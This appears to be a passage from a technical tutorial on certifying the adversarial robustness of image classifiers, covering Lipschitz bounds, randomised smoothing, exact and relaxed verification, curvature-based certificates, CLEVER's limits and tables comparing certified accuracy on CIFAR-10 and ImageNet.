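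A function with this property is called L-Lipschitz. The difference between two logits is the product of z with a vector that contains one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the difference changes by at most √2·Lε, and the safe radius is

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Suppose a model with Lipschitz constant L = 1 classifies an image with a margin of 0.9. If L bounds each logit separately, the safe radius is 0.9/2 = 0.45. If L bounds the whole logit vector, the safe radius is 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.64, which is enough to certify the image at radius 0.5.

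The √2 formula, which certifies a radius of margin/(√2L), can produce a false certificate if L bounds how fast each logit changes separately, rather than how fast the whole logit vector changes. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel of value t, and the logits are z₁ = t and z₂ = 1 − t. At t = 0.95 the margin is 0.9, and the decision boundary at t = 0.5 is 0.45 away. Each logit changes by 1 per unit change in t, but using L = 1 would certify a radius of 0.64, which extends past the boundary. The vector of both logits changes by √2 per unit, so the correct constant is L = √2, which gives a radius of 0.45.

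### Finding the constant

A linear layer stretches ℓ2 distances by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a ReLU layer doesn't stretch them. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid Lipschitz constant L for the network. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* uses this product because computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far larger than the network's true constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and the radius certified using the product is a quarter of the radius that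 the true constant would give.

Ordinary training also does nothing to keep the Lipschitz constant small. On MNIST, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a certified constant of 140.6 for an ordinary network and about 10 for networks trained with a limit on the constant. The constrained networks were also slightly more accurate. If these constants apply to the whole logit vector, certifying a radius of 1 requires a logit margin of 199 on the ordinary network and about 14 on the others. The constants are hard to interpret without the margins, because multiplying all the logits by 1,000 multiplies both by 1,000 and leaves the certified radius unchanged.

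Brau and colleagues show the same effect on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which dropped to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only about 0.34, but that was enough to certify a radius of 0.24.

Most Lipschitz certificates therefore come from networks built to have L = 1. These networks usually have orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. A penalty during training makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal, so the evaluator still has to bound how much they can stretch an input. Other designs compute each matrix from a formula whose result is always orthogonal, or restrict each training update to the set of orthogonal matrices.

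*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) explains that layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can shrink a gradient but never enlarge it, so a deep network may end up far less sensitive than its Lipschitz bound allows. Its margins are then small, and so are the radii it can certify. Orthogonal layers avoid this by preserving the gradient's length. Training must also reward large margins, and Li and colleagues used a loss with a target margin of 0.7071 on CIFAR-10, which is the margin that certifies a radius of 0.5.

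Certifying an image takes a single forward pass, but the restrictions on the network usually reduce its accuracy and rule out some popular designs. For example, standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### When the certifier is wrong

A certificate can be wrong if the code does not correctly implement the proof. The power method, a common way to compute a layer's largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable faults in the reference code of GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. According to Brau and colleagues, one demonstration reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as certified at radius 1.58, although adversarial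 examples existed within that radius.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier and proved its code correct with a program verifier, but some problems with floating-point rounding remain. The Lipschitz constant must also cover everything between the pixels and the logits, including any standardisation of the inputs.

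Attacking the certified images is an easy way to test the certifier, because a single adversarial example clearly inside a certified radius shows that the proof or its implementation is wrong.

### Voting under random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the network's Lipschitz constant altogether. It turns any classifier f into a new one, g, which returns the class that f gives most often when one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image. Lecuyer and colleagues had proved a first guarantee for g, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest one possible. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within

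$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.80 and p_B = 0.15, R is 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.036) = 0.47.

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof shows that, among all classifiers f with the same p_A, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ loses its majority soonest as the image moves by δ. Its probability of still choosing the first class is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half until ‖δ‖₂ reaches R. The radius therefore holds for every classifier with that p_A.

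The noise test for spotting weak defences uses the same formula, but it gives a distance for the original model, and only if the boundary is nearly flat. The guarantee here does not require that assumption because it applies to g.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noised copies of the image and take the most common class as a guess.
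2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and R = σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The procedure estimates p_A on fresh copies because the guessed class's frequency in the sample used to choose it would tend to overestimate p_A. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the guessed class. The lower bound on p_A is about 0.989, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so R is about 1.145. The procedure also replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, which reduces R. In the earlier example, R would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.42.

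### How the number of samples limits the radius

Even if all n copies get the same class, the best lower bound on p_A is α^{1/n}, so the certified radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^{1/n}). With α = 0.001, the limits are:

| Noised copies | Largest certified radius | With σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

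With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, nothing can be certified at radius 1, even for a model that never errs under noise. Certified accuracy therefore falls abruptly to zero at a maximum radius set by σ and the number of copies, not by the model. Raising σ increases this maximum much faster than taking more samples does, but the noise then hides more of the image. Without any attack, the ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

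Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2019 graphics card. At that speed, the full CIFAR-10 test set takes about 42 hours, and the ImageNet results cover only 500 images.

### What a smoothing certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the vote g, not to the network f inside it, so an attacker may still fool f with a tiny perturbation. Someone who certifies g but deploys f to save time has no guarantee.

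In practice, g's output is estimated from a limited number of noisy copies of the input, so Cohen and colleagues let the deployed classifier abstain when the vote is too close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker working within the certified radius can push the vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain much more often. If abstentions count as failures, the certificate must be stricter and require the winning class to stay ahead by some margin.

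The failure probability α bounds the chance that the noise drawn during certification leads to a wrong certificate, not the fraction of perturbations that succeed. At α = 0.001, the expected number of wrong certificates over 10,000 images is at most ten. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that such an error rate is unacceptable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more samples. By the formula, however, reducing α to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies lowers the radius in the example above only from 1.145 to about 1.135.

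Smoothing works only if the base classifier f can classify noisy images correctly. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noised images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead used an off-the-shelf diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier, without further training of either model.

An evaluator who wants an upper bound for g as well has to attack the vote. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the attack averages the probability of the correct class over the noised copies and then takes the logarithm:

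$$L(x') = -\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_y(x' + \delta_j)\right)$$

Averaging the cross-entropy losses instead works badly. If the correct class has probability 0.9 on one copy and 0.001 on another, the averaged loss gives the probability gradient of the second copy 900 times as much weight, even though the model already misclassifies that copy. The formula above weights both equally. Salman and colleagues found little benefit from using more than 128 copies per step.

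### Exact and relaxed verification

An exact verifier writes the network and the ball around the image as a system of constraints, with an on-off variable for each unit. A solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. A binary search over the radius gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example to any desired precision. Running time limits the size of the networks that can be verified this way. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had handled more than about 100,000 units, and networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn.

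Relaxed verification is faster because it replaces each on-off unit with a simpler set that contains all its possible outputs. Suppose a unit's input can range from −1 to 1. At an input of 0 its true output is 0, but the usual relaxation allows any output up to 0.5, the height of the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) at that point. If the model classifies the image correctly even for the worst outputs the relaxation allows, the image is certified. If not, the failure may come from an output that the real network can't produce. The looseness builds up from layer to layer and shrinks the certified radius.

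A third way to reason about the network uses curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. Suppose the margin against one rival is m, its gradient has length G, and the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance. At a distance r, the margin is then at least m − Gr − ½Kr², which stays positive for

$$r < \frac{\sqrt{G^2 + 2Km} - G}{K}$$

In the DeepFool example with m = 2 and G = 5, treating the model as linear put the boundary at a distance of 0.4. If K is 10, the formula proves that there is no error within a distance of 0.31.

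Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, get a larger radius from the same kind of bound. They write f for the margin against the rival and minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \eta\, f(x')$$

over x′. On the decision boundary f is zero, so there the expression is half the squared distance from x. Its minimum over all x′ can't be larger than the smallest of these values, which makes it a lower bound for any η. The curvature bound shows for which η the expression has a single valley, so that gradient descent reliably finds the bottom. The best certificate comes from the η with the highest minimum. If that minimum lies exactly on the decision boundary, the point found there is provably the closest one, and the lower and upper bounds meet.

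Singla and Feizi checked how often this happens on MNIST, with and without a training penalty on curvature:

| Layers | Closest point proved, no penalty | Closest point proved, with penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24% | 44.17% | 98.77% | 98.30% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 22.59% | 98.52% | 97.60% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 19.53% | 98.22% | 95.24% |

A related calculation searches for the lowest margin within a fixed ball. At radius 0.5, it provably found the worst perturbation for every image on the three networks trained with the penalty, so no other attack could do better on those networks at that radius. This proof is much stronger evidence than agreement among several attacks.

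Unless they say otherwise, Singla and Feizi consider only the class with the second-highest logit, so a full certificate would require repeating the calculation for every other class and keeping the smallest radius. They also ignore the pixel limits, so the closest point may not be a valid image, though the radius still holds. The method needs smooth activations such as sigmoids, so it doesn't apply to deep ReLU networks. Its curvature bound also grows quickly with depth. For a four-layer network, the average certified radius was 0.0045 with ordinary training and 1.05 with a small curvature penalty.

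At radius 1.58 on MNIST, their certified accuracy was 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% for two-, three- and four-layer networks. Networks trained for relaxed verification reached about 45% at each depth.

### An estimated bound is no bound

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that resembles a certified radius but is an estimate rather than a proof. CLEVER computes the gradient at many random points near the image, uses the gradients' lengths to estimate the largest slope in the neighbourhood, and divides the margin by that estimate. If the steepest region is small, the sample may miss it, and the score is then too large.

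Ian Goodfellow shows how easily this happens in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Take a fragile network and round every pixel up to one of 255 levels first:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255\,x \rceil}{255}$$

The network behaves almost exactly as before and is just as fragile. However, h is a staircase function, flat except at its jumps, so the slope is zero at almost every random point. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and scores it as extremely robust.

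Restricting CLEVER to functions without jumps does not make it reliable. Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz, but the ramps can be made so narrow that sampling is arbitrarily unlikely to hit any of them. Rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have the same effect, and CLEVER does not detect when this happens.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method uses logits, which avoids saturation, and samples widely enough to get out of a small masked region. It accepts that non-differentiable layers remain a concern. Using logits and sampling widely make some failures less likely, but they don't turn the score into a lower bound. Weng and colleagues had themselves tabulated how often the score on ImageNet exceeded the length of a perturbation found by an attack, and on any such image the score is wrong as a bound.

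Smoothing and CLEVER both rely on random samples, but only smoothing gives a certificate, because it estimates a probability and the error of such an estimate has a known limit for any model. CLEVER estimates a maximum. Without further assumptions about the function, no finite sample can rule out a higher value somewhere else.

### Reading the gap between the bounds

Li and colleagues report both bounds for the same CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over five training runs. They certify at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and presumably attack at the same radius, though they don't repeat it beside the attack results.

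| Status | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Model errs before any change | 27.84% |
| PGD finds an adversarial example | 8.04% |
| Neither an adversarial example nor a proof | 5.86% |
| Certified | 58.26% |

Robust accuracy is therefore between 58.26% and 64.12%. Most of the images that are neither certified nor broken are probably robust, because different attacks gave similar results. A single gradient step left 64.24% accuracy, almost the same as PGD, which suggests that the loss is close to linear at this small radius and that adversarial examples are easy to find where they exist. The Boundary Attack, run on 100 images, also broke about as many as one would expect from PGD. A tighter certificate would thus probably narrow the gap more than a stronger attack would. On a model where attacks disagree widely, it would be better to guess that most of these images are not robust and that a stronger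 attack would narrow the gap more.

A narrow gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD doesn't mean that a model is robust. A model that always gives the same answer would have no gap. An older network in the same comparison had a gap of only about five points, but its certified accuracy was 50.60% and its accuracy under PGD was 55.53%.

The two figures also have to describe the same model at the same radius. An evaluator who smooths a network and certifies its majority vote can't use the result as a lower bound on the original network's robust accuracy.

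### Certified accuracy by radius

The next table gives certified accuracy for smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers. The 2019 rows come from Cohen and colleagues, who trained with noise, and from Salman and colleagues, who added adversarial training. The last row is for a classifier fine-tuned to take a denoiser's output as input, from *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024).

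| Smoothed classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, 2019 | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| Adversarial training, 2019 | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| The same with pre-training and semi-supervised learning, 2019 | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned behind a denoiser, 2024 | 64.1% | 57.2% | 48.1% | 40.3% | 25.9% | not given |

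The 2019 rows show the best classifier at each radius, so the results in a row may come from different models. The 2024 row shows a single model with σ = 0.5, which puts it at a disadvantage at small radii.

For networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant, LipNeXt has the best recent certified accuracy. Researchers usually test these networks at smaller radii, so a high accuracy can mislead readers who don't check the radius.

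| CIFAR-10 network with L = 1 | Before attack | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | 72.2% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| AOL, 2022 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, larger and with generated images, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The larger LipNeXt model loses about nine points of certified accuracy for every 0.1 increase in radius. AOL starts far lower but falls more slowly, and it overtakes the smaller LipNeXt model at a radius of 0.42. Neither of these two models was trained on generated images. Part of the progress since 2019 comes from more training data. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points.

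A straight line through the figures for the larger LipNeXt model gives a certified accuracy of roughly 72% at radius 0.25 and 49% at 0.5. The best smoothed classifiers of 2019 reached 81% and 63% at the same radii. Smoothing still certifies more images, but it requires 100,000 forward passes per image instead of one and has a small chance of error.

On ImageNet the difference is larger. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. Salman and colleagues raised the figures to 56% at 0.5 and 28% at 2, and in 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a ready-made denoiser to reach 71% at 0.5. In 2026 LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, certified 41.2% at 0.14 and 22.4% at 1, using two separately trained models that correctly classified 57.0% and 41.0% of unaltered images, respectively.

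Denoisers also perform worse at large radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the decline to errors in the diffusion model's noise estimates, which give the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to handle such images raised certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

The top model on RobustBench keeps 84.97% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, well above any of the certified figures at that radius. It is an ordinary adversarially trained network, and none of these methods is likely to certify it as it stands. The product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is probably far too large to give a useful bound, the network is too big for exact solvers, and smoothing would certify the smoothed classifier rather than the network itself.
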